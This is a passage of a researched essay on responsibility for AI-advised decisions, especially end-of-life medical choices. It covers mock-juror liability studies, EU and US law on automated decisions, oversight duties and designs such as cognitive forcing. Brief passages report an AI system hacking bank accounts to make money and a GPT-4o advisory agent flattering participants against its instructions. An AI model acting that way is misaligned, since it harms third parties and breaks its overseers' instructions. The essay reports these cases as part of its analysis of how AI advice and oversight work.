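Leib's evaluators could assign responsibility to an AI, but a US court cannot find an AI at fault, because it is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The jurors divided the fault again after learning that the AI could not bear any.

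About 36% of the jurors had blamed the AI in at least one case. Three of them started with the same division: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When they divided the blame again without the AI, one gave its 15% to the company. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, so the company's share fell even though this juror had first put some of the blame on its product.

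Some of the AI's fault went to someone other than the company in 71 of 97 judgments (73%). Those judgments are failures if the company should absorb all of that fault, but this is a demanding standard, since even proportional scaling fails it. The user or the victim received more blame than proportional scaling would give them in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). Even that figure may be too high, because people who answer the same question twice often give slightly different numbers, and Nguyen and colleagues had no group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list.

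Observers may blame an AI more when it acts than when it advises. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They rated the AI's ability to foresee the result at 67.9 and the user's at 38.1. When an AI system can only recommend, a person takes the last step, and observers tend to give that step a lot of weight.

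Doctors seem to expect to be blamed if something goes wrong after they use AI. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% said the clinician alone would be responsible, and most of the others named the clinician together with the hospital or the developer. Nobody named the developer alone. The survey was very small, and its percentages are consistent with a total of 29 responses.

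Who pays also depends on the liability rule. Suppose a jury puts 30% of the fault for a patient's death on the physician and 70% on the developer. Under proportionate liability, each pays for their own share. Under joint and several liability, the family may collect everything from the physician, which matters if the developer has gone bankrupt. From December 9, 2026, the EU will apply strict liability to newly released AI products, so people harmed by a defective one will not have to prove that its maker was negligent. Colorado's 2026 law is narrower. In discrimination cases, it divides fault between developers and deployers when an automated system has "materially influenced" an important decision, so calling the system's output advice does not remove the developer from the case.

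### Whether refusing advice makes a physician look worse

The freedom to refuse an AI's advice is worth less if refusing it makes a person liable. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of a group of US adults one of four versions of a malpractice case. In every version, a hospital's AI system recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. Her physician gives either the recommended dose or the other one, and the treatment harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

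Accepting the standard recommendation scored 5.77 and rejecting it scored 3.87. But a physician who rejects the standard dose is also giving an unusual one, so this comparison mixes two possible faults. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose separates them:

| People judging the case | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
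|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians, 2023–2024 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In a 2020 experiment, going against the AI lowered a physician's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose she gave, while departing from standard care lowered it by only 0.68. Tobia and colleagues point out that the AI had been right in both versions where she overruled it, so people judged her more harshly for rejecting good advice than for accepting bad advice.

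The later rows come from *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), in which Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. They conclude that the US result held up. The pattern did, but going against the AI lowered a physician's score by 0.42 points, down from 1.22 in the original experiment. The public may have become less impressed by AI between 2020 and 2023, or the difference may come from changes in the wording and the sample, since Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of their US participants, mostly under rules about attention and completion. Among German adults, going against the AI lowered the score by 0.30 points for the standard dose and by almost nothing for the other. One of the German physicians' scores is printed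 as 60.07 on the seven-point scale, presumably a misprint for 6.07.

The evidence from radiology is cleaner because an AI can flag an abnormality that a radiologist then misses. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how a team led by Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird asked more than 1,300 people to judge a lawsuit against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. When the case did not mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

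These figures show how strongly the risk of a lawsuit could push a physician to agree with an AI. Suppose that either she or the AI is right, that a mistake in either direction would do equal harm, and that a jury would find against her 50% of the time if she wrongly agreed and 75% of the time if she wrongly disagreed. She would then minimize her legal risk by overruling the AI only if she is at least 60% sure that it is wrong. If she is 55% sure, refusing would be better for the patient, but complying would be legally safer for her. *Explainability matters* (2025), on liability in health care, reaches a similar view that following the machine appears to be legally safer.

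When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, telling participants acting as jurors how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. Brown University reports that disclosing error rates also helped radiologists who had contradicted the AI. No such error rate exists for advice on whether to withdraw a ventilator, because nobody can count the system's moral errors.

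A physician can also protect herself by showing that she examined the case before consulting the AI. In a 2026 experiment by the same group, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. Jurors apparently care whether the physician formed her own judgment, but a majority still found fault with the radiologist who read the scan twice. Baird said of the incentive this creates, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether the extra reading would help when the AI also misses the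 bleed.

All of these jurors read short summaries, without hearing from lawyers or opposing experts or deliberating with other jurors. Each case also began with harm. When a radiologist correctly overrules an AI, there is no harm to sue over, so the experiments cannot show any benefit from refusing bad advice.

If Mrs. Dahl's physician withdraws the ventilator, the son may sue, but the physician can show the jury that the AI system recommended withdrawal. If the physician continues invasive treatment for a month and Mrs. Dahl dies anyway, the daughter may sue, and her lawyer can show the jury the same recommendation. If jurors treat moral advice as they treat medical advice, the recommendation therefore makes withdrawal legally safer than continuing, even though both choices are defensible. Texas law grants immunity to physicians who follow its committee procedure. An AI system's recommendation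 carries no such immunity, but a jury might still give some weaker protection to a physician who followed it.

### When advice counts as the decision

Under European data protection law, advice can count as a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions include explicit consent. An organization might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

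The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed a version of this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, who had a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decisions. This is the argument for the advisory label, applied to a commercial service.

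The Court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22 if the score were treated as only a "preparatory act". The applicant would then have no right to an explanation from either company, because the agency would not have made a decision and the bank did not know how the agency had calculated the score. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

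The judgment depends on what lenders did in practice. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, stresses the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". This is close to a legal test for de facto authority, but it shows only how often the bank followed the score, which doesn't by itself show that the score changed any decision.

It is unclear whether the same reasoning would apply to a written recommendation about a patient. The SCHUFA case concerned a probability calculated from personal data, and Mrs. Dahl's physician chose which facts to enter. But if a hospital in the EU had its physicians sign whatever the system recommended, the advisory label under the output would be a poor defense. The Court left open whether a German exemption allowed SCHUFA's scoring, and the law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the court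 in Wiesbaden to decide this.

Later law has strengthened some protections and loosened others. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU strengthened the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had turned down a customer because of an automated credit check, and the Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach its result, and that a formula alone was not enough. The UK loosened its rules the same year. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law and permits most solely automated decisions with safeguards, though it keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a person's signature alone should not be enough to take a decision out of that category. In November 2025 the European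 Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22, as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed.

### Risk scores in sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), an American court faced with a similar problem trusted the judge who had made the decision. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned that COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk, ruled out probation and sent him to prison for six years. Loomis appealed, partly because the company kept its method secret, so he could not challenge the score's accuracy.

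The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider such a score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies have questioned whether the scores overstate the risk posed by minority offenders.

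The court made the score advisory, added a disclaimer, and accepted the judge's assurance that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may well have been right, since Loomis had a criminal record and the charges were serious. But Krügel and colleagues found that people are often wrong about how they would have judged without advice, and a judge who has seen the score can nearly always find other reasons for a sentence. Requiring the judge to write those reasons down makes him answerable, but it cannot show that the score had no influence.

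The CJEU relied on a finding about how often a low score led to refusal, while the Wisconsin court relied on the reasons one judge gave for one defendant's sentence. A system could easily pass the Wisconsin test and fail the European one if every decision-maker wrote a good independent justification but nearly every decision matched the advice.

### Whether the physician can check the basis of the advice

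In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a professional could check its recommendations. Congress decided in 2016 that software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, and so does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four conditions. It may not analyze medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as the patient's record or published guidelines. It must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. And it must be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

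This is a better test than a label because it requires the maker to provide something the physician can use. Software labeled "advisory only" would fail the test if it gave no reasons. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA was also wary of software that gives one specific answer instead of a set of options. The agency relaxed this in January 2026 for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. Mrs. Dahl's case has two defensible options, so the change doesn't apply to it.

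If the FDA regarded the system's output as a treatment recommendation, the maker could point to its page of reasoning. But the physician would struggle to review why the system gave the daughter's memory more weight than the son's plea, especially if the written reasons had not produced the recommendation.

The FDA test also concerns whether the software is meant to make review possible, and a physician with eleven other patients may not do the review. A physician who does it may still miss an error. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up most of their correct answers when a citation seemed to support the model's mistake. The test can therefore keep a physician answerable, because she had the means to check, without making it likely that she will catch an error.

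### Duties to oversee the machine

The EU's AI Act explicitly refers to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for a person to decide on. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

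These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed their August 2026 start date. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for purposes that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot that a physician consults about Mrs. Dahl might fall into neither group.

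Awareness of automation bias is also a modest aim. Ibrahim and colleagues placed banners above a flattering chatbot, which made people trust it less but did not reliably reduce its influence. A maker could formally meet the duty by training physicians to define automation bias.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal scholar Ben Green, surveys 41 policies that require or encourage such oversight. Green objects to the whole approach because people mostly cannot provide the oversight, since they follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and because the policies make things worse by lending legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency can buy a tool that it could not justify using without oversight, assign an employee to oversee it and tell critics that a human decides. When the tool fails, the blame falls on the employee instead of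 the officials who bought it or the company that sold it, so a rule meant to improve safety creates a moral crumple zone.

*Loomis* fits Green's account fairly well. The court acknowledged in its warnings that COMPAS might be unreliable and biased, but allowed its use because the sentencing judge had discretion.

Those who favor oversight duties can answer that Green's argument goes too far, because people catch some errors even if they miss many. In the lung pathology study by Guo and colleagues, pathologists who had been right on their own kept the right diagnosis about two-thirds of the time when the AI was wrong. A duty can also give the overseer bargaining power. A physician whose hospital must by law give her training and authority has a stronger case for an extra hour with Mrs. Dahl's chart than one who has only a line of text on a screen. The patient's family also needs somebody who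 can hear an objection and change the decision.

Green does not want to remove people from these decisions, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. He would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that there is evidence people can oversee it as planned. The public should then be able to review and reject the proposal. This seems right for hospitals too, because a duty that falls only on the physician adds to her blame without improving her ability to judge. Requiring the hospital to produce evidence might reveal that she cannot do what the label implies.

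Some intensive care specialists would go further for a case like this one. In *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*, Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026) sort uses of language models into three tiers by how much harm a mistake could do and whether it could be reversed. For middle-tier uses, such as summarizing guidelines, they rely on something like the advisory label, under which the output is "advisory rather than directive" and the clinician treats it like information from a junior colleague. They put end-of-life decisions in the top tier, which they consider unsuitable for routine use outside closely governed research or pilot projects. The tiers are based on the judgment of six authors, not on trials. But under this scheme, whoever at the hospital had allowed the system to make such a recommendation would be the first to answer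 for its advice to withdraw Mrs. Dahl's ventilator.

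## Tests of designs that keep the choice with the person

Software can require Mrs. Dahl's physician to do more than read an advisory label. It can hide its recommendation until the physician enters her own view, present the evidence without a recommendation, question her reasons, or hold an order until she writes down her reasons. These designs support different parts of owning a choice: the judgment, the reasons and the acceptance. However, most tests of these designs used tasks with a right answer.

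### Judging before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test of cognitive forcing. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others were given one of three forms of cognitive forcing: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

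| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | — | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still followed it about half the time and did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The three forms of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

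Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people under cognitive forcing resisted good advice as well as bad, which cancelled most of their gain. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67% of the time under cognitive forcing.

Buçinca and her co-authors also report that cognitive forcing did more for people who enjoy demanding mental work, but the gap depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among these people and from 3% to 6% among the rest. The gains in finding the ingredient alone were similar, at 21 and 17 percentage points.

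Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. That task is much closer to hospital work than swapping ingredients is. *Who Does What?* notes that cognitive forcing made automation bias worse in some studies.

People who make their own judgment before seeing moral advice can still be swayed by it. In two of the studies by Landes and colleagues, participants changed answers they had already given. Neither study included people who skipped the first judgment, so making one may have reduced the advice's influence without removing it.

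### Whether the physician or the AI should go first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour for up to six written cases. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps.

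In the second-opinion group, physicians first did all this with their usual reference sources. They then gave the case and their answers to a customized version of GPT-4, which produced its own analysis, a table of where the physician and the system agreed and disagreed, and a critique of each diagnosis. The physicians then kept or revised their answers. In the first-opinion group, physicians gave the system the case at the start and saw its analysis before writing their own.

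The second-opinion group averaged 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterward. The first-opinion group averaged 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% was not significant, and the study had only enough participants to detect a difference of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would matter most to a patient, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval from 1.1 to 16), so judging before seeing the AI's analysis may have made physicians less accurate.

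One possible reason is that the physicians' answers influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time in the first-opinion group and 48% of the time in the second-opinion group, where it had received the physician's answers with the case and been instructed to disregard them. A physician in that position thinks she is getting an independent second opinion, but it partly repeats her own. A simple remedy is for the software to generate its analysis before it receives hers and keep each hidden until both are finished.

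The second-opinion order also left a record of how answers changed after the AI's analysis. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. A hospital that kept only the final answers would not know about those 12 declines. Some physicians would have improved their answers on a second look without any AI, so the record doesn't isolate the AI's effect. Of the 43 physicians in this group, 14 asked the AI nothing further. All 14 still changed something, but the scores don't show whether they weighed the AI's reasons or copied its conclusions.

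People who have already formed an answer may also be less inclined to check it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of medical imaging, participants who noticed something the AI had not flagged asked for a second opinion 11% of the time if they saw the AI's findings from the start, and 6% of the time if they judged first. The numbers are small and imprecise, but they are some evidence against the idea that judging first always makes people more careful.

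Another approach is to warn physicians when a recommendation may be wrong. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's (95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9). Software that gives moral advice could similarly warn people when other models would have recommended the opposite.

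Suppose the hospital adopts the second-opinion order for Mrs. Dahl. Before her physician can see the system's recommendation, she has to enter "withdraw", "continue" or "undecided", along with the fact that weighs most with her. She enters "withdraw" and "what the daughter remembers". The screen then shows the recommendation, which the system prepared without using her entry, and she has to keep her answer or change it. She has formed some kind of judgment before seeing the recommendation, but a physician in a hurry could still type anything to reach the next screen.

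### Evidence for and against each option

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes the usual kind of decision support as "recommend and defend", in which the system gives an answer and then explains why it is correct. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed an alternative he called evaluative AI. The person deciding picks an option to examine, and the system shows the evidence for and against it or compares it with another option. The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it need not recommend any.

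With this design, Mrs. Dahl's physician sees two headings, "withdraw" and "continue". She opens "continue" first. The system lists the son's request, the lack of a written directive and the chance that the neurologist will know more in two weeks as reasons in favor, and what the daughter remembers and the burdens of another month on a ventilator as reasons against. She then opens "withdraw" and reads the evidence on that side. The system gives no verdict, so she has to weigh the evidence herself. Its role is close to that of a human consultant under the ASBH's draft standards when more than one course is acceptable.

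The design supports the decider's judgment and gives her evidence she can use in her reasoning, but people can still treat that evidence as if it settled the answer. In the experiment in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), participants used the evidence more often when the system tied it to each possible answer than when it recommended one. When two answers had similar support, however, many simply followed the evidence and got the answer wrong. Participants who saw an explanation without knowing which answer it supported tended to ignore it. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes earlier work in which this approach improved decisions without taking longer, but that is weak evidence that it improves decisions in general.

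The physician faces the same problem if "withdraw" has five points in its favor and "continue" has two. Counting the points is easier than weighing them, and the count depends on how finely the system's designer divided them.

In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that lists treatment options with the conditions under which each makes sense. 250 physicians in China each wrote plans for nine cases, three without help, three with reference material and three with the system. The researchers scored the plans out of 100 for how fully they covered requirements set by a panel of senior physicians. The plans averaged 53 without help, 61 with the reference material and 66 with the system.

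A physician who copied the system's text would also have scored well, so the result is weak evidence about whose judgment the plans expressed. In Wang and colleagues' example, the system also ranked the options, which reintroduces a recommendation. Several of the authors work for Medlinker, a medical technology company. Still, conditions would be useful in Mrs. Dahl's case. If the system advised "Continue for two weeks if the neurologist expects a clearer prognosis by then," her physician would need to find out what the neurologist expects, rather than just accept an answer such as "withdraw."

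### Arguing the other side from the decider's own values

An adviser could instead make the best case against what the person is inclined to do, in terms she cares about. Park and colleagues tested whether people would want such an adviser. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers.

In one dilemma, a person has to choose between attending a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because going would show that they cared. A second recommended the party because it would strengthen their reputation. The third appealed to care for the friend but recommended staying home, because a lasting friendship also means not overextending yourself.

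Participants said which adviser they would ask about a similar decision. In 40% of cases, they chose the one that shared their values but recommended the other option. In 31%, they chose the one that shared their values and recommended the option those values favored, and in 29%, they chose the one that recommended that option but did not share their values. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear alternatives grounded in what they already care about.

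The preference is modest, since picking at random would give each adviser 33%. It also didn't last when participants chose among the same advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment. The gap moved 12.9 percentage points toward the adviser that matched on both counts, and no adviser had a clear lead. The researchers also inferred the favored option from the questionnaire, not from what participants would have decided.

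The experiment measured which adviser people would consult, not whether the advice changed their judgment. An argument based on the physician's own values might help make the choice hers, because she could repeat it to the son and mean it. It might also be harder to resist, in which case the adviser would gain influence by learning her values. In Mrs. Dahl's case, tailoring the argument to the physician would also appeal to the wrong person's values, because Mrs. Dahl's should matter most.

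### Questions about the decider's own reasons

Some designs, which their proponents call "reflection machines" or "Socratic assistants", ask questions instead of giving advice. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) argues that such systems could help people notice their moral blind spots, and connects this to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control. The aim is for the person deciding to have better reasons that are still her own.

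Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, built one for big life decisions. The user first writes down everything they think about the decision. A language model then sorts the thoughts into internal ones (feelings and values), external ones (facts, constraints and other people), experiential ones (past events) and others, and counts the details that support each. The program uses two numbers for each category:

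attention = number of thoughts + number of supporting details

average depth = attention ÷ number of thoughts

It then asks about either the category that has received the least attention or a thought the user has barely developed. It offers no opinions or solutions of its own.

Suppose Mrs. Dahl's physician writes down three external thoughts: the prognosis with two details, the daughter's memory with one, and the son's wish with none. The category scores 6 for attention (three thoughts plus three details) and 2 for average depth. The physician also mentions, without elaborating, an earlier patient who woke after four weeks. That experiential thought scores 1 on both measures. She writes nothing about her own feelings or values. The program would therefore ask either what she feels about the decision or what happened with the earlier patient. She has to answer before it asks anything else,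 and then makes the decision without seeing a recommendation.

The second question is reasonable, but it could easily move her toward waiting another month. A system can push someone toward an option without recommending it, by choosing which of their thoughts they should dwell on.

Tarvirdians and colleagues tested the program with 128 people who were facing a major decision. Half used it, and half used a simpler agent that had the same language model and general aims but kept no record of the user's thoughts. People who used the full program combined more kinds of thinking in their writing and rated its support more highly. Those who used the simpler agent all wrote in similar, mostly analytical language, which is evidence that the choice of questions shapes what people think about. The study didn't record what anyone decided.

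A larger trial had a less encouraging result. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined the conversations from a four-day program to help young adults choose a career. The trial randomly assigned people either to discuss a series of questions with a GPT-4o agent or to answer nearly the same questions on a form. It ran first with 165 students and then with a national sample, of whom 224 finished.

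In the national sample, people who had talked with the agent ended slightly less committed to a career and slightly more doubtful. They also identified a little less with their commitments, meaning they felt less strongly that the choice was theirs. This measure of identification is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether someone accepts a choice as their own. The effects were very small (standardized coefficients of 0.04 to 0.08). But the same people were more flexible about their careers and, a month later, were exploring a wider range of them.

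Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 turns of conversation to find out why. The form asked for each decision once, while the agent asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most often ended up the most doubtful. This may partly be because people with more doubts give an agent more occasions to ask again. Either way, the recommendation to limit how often the agent asks for a decision, and to let it accept "I don't know yet", is sensible. For Mrs. Dahl's physician, that answer might be the right one, and a good reason to call a family meeting.

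### Writing down reasons before acting

A hospital could also require the physician to write her reasons in the chart before the software releases the order. The AMA expects written reasons only from physicians who decline a consultant's recommendation, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court expects them from judges who have seen a risk score. A rule for Mrs. Dahl's case could cover both choices and require the physician to record her main reason and the best argument against her decision.

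Written reasons protect answerability more directly than the other designs do, because the son can read them. They protect her judgment only if she writes them before she reads the recommendation, because then they can't rationalize the advice. The chart also shows whether they changed.

There appears to be no test of such a duty for moral decisions. The career trial comes closest because its comparison group wrote out answers alone. That group ended slightly more settled than the people who talked to the agent. But the trial compared writing only with talking, and no participant had to justify a decision to anyone else.

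The obvious weakness is that the physician could paste a paragraph from the system's page of reasoning into the chart, which would leave the chart with reasons she doesn't hold. The hospital could make this harder by asking for information unavailable to the system, such as what the son said when she explained the prognosis to him.

### Instructions to general-purpose assistants

A private user asking whether to move a parent into a nursing home will probably ask a general chatbot, which has none of these steps. How much of the decision stays with the user then depends on how the developer trained the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues note that developers often train models on examples generated from written specifications, or "constitutions", that set out how the model should behave.

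Instructions of this kind are difficult to enforce. In the career trial, the agent kept to its limit on reply length, which anyone can check by counting. It was also told not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but Nepal and colleagues found that it praised participants in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. It didn't follow these rules about manner under either of the two versions of the instructions tested. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better. But "help people reach their own decision" is also a rule about manner, and a developer can't tell from the instruction alone whether the assistant follows it.

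Sharma and colleagues offer a partial check on Claude. In the conversations they flagged, Claude gave verdicts on partners and relatives without first helping users clarify their own values. These conversations were a small, deliberately selected share of the total, so they don't show how often Claude leaves such decisions with the user.

### Time, annoyance, accuracy and steering

The extra time is small for a decision to stop life support. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, judging first added about a minute to each case, or a minute and a half among physicians who followed the instructions. A hospital could also reserve the step for irreversible decisions. But while software can delay the physician, it can't give her the free hour she needs to talk to the family. If she has eleven other patients, she may spend the delay thinking about them.

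Annoyance is a more practical worry, because people work around steps they dislike. Six of the 43 physicians in the second-opinion group departed from the instructions, in some cases by pasting in the case without their own answers. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can increase mental load and worsen performance. But the evidence that people dislike these steps is weaker than commonly assumed. Participants in the carbohydrate experiment rated cognitive forcing as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they didn't like it significantly less. People who liked and trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong, so hospitals shouldn't rely on user satisfaction when choosing a design.

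The most serious objection is that these designs also lead people to reject good advice. At the rates implied by the carbohydrate experiment, cognitive forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. Many medical systems are wrong less often than that, so patients would bear the additional errors, which is the harm David Enoch warns about in his defense of deference.

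This seems right for facts. If an AI system predicts survival better than the physician does, the hospital should show her the prediction at once. But nobody can say that she loses accuracy by first judging for herself whether to stop the ventilator given that prediction. The software could show its factual findings immediately and hold back only its recommendation until she has judged. None of the experiments above tested this design, and facts and recommendations would be hard to separate cleanly, since a summary of the facts can also favor one side.

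Steering is hardest to remove from designs that ask questions. A physician may not notice that four of the five questions were about the son. It would help to use a fixed list with the same questions about each option, and to publish that list. A form may also put less pressure on people than an agent does, because it doesn't respond when they hesitate. Researchers could measure any remaining steering by randomly assigning physicians different lists of questions about the same case and comparing their decisions.

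### Which designs researchers have tested on moral choices

The tests on moral dilemmas do not show whether any of these designs reduces the influence of advice. The career and life decisions in the second group below may raise moral questions, but the researchers did not study them as moral choices.

| Kind of task | Design | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Judging before the advice | Landes and colleagues | Advice still moved answers, but everyone judged first |
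| Moral dilemmas | Arguing the other side from the person's values | Park and colleagues | 40% chose this adviser, against 33% by chance; effect on judgment not measured |
| Personal decisions | Questions about neglected thoughts | Tarvirdians and colleagues | Broader reflection than with a simpler agent; decisions not measured |
| Personal decisions | Questions from an agent, compared with written answers on a form | Nepal and colleagues | Slightly less commitment and more doubt with the agent |
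| Factual tasks only | Cognitive forcing | Buçinca and colleagues | Less over-reliance, no gain in overall accuracy |
| Factual tasks only | Physician first or AI first | Everett and colleagues | Similar overall scores; AI first better on final diagnosis and next steps |
| Factual tasks only | Accuracy figures and a traffic light | *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* | Reasoning scores 7.6 points higher |
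| Factual tasks only | Evidence for and against, no verdict | *From Evidence to Decision* | More use of evidence, but many errors when the evidence was close |
| Factual tasks only | Treatment options with conditions | Wang and colleagues | Fuller plans; ownership not measured |
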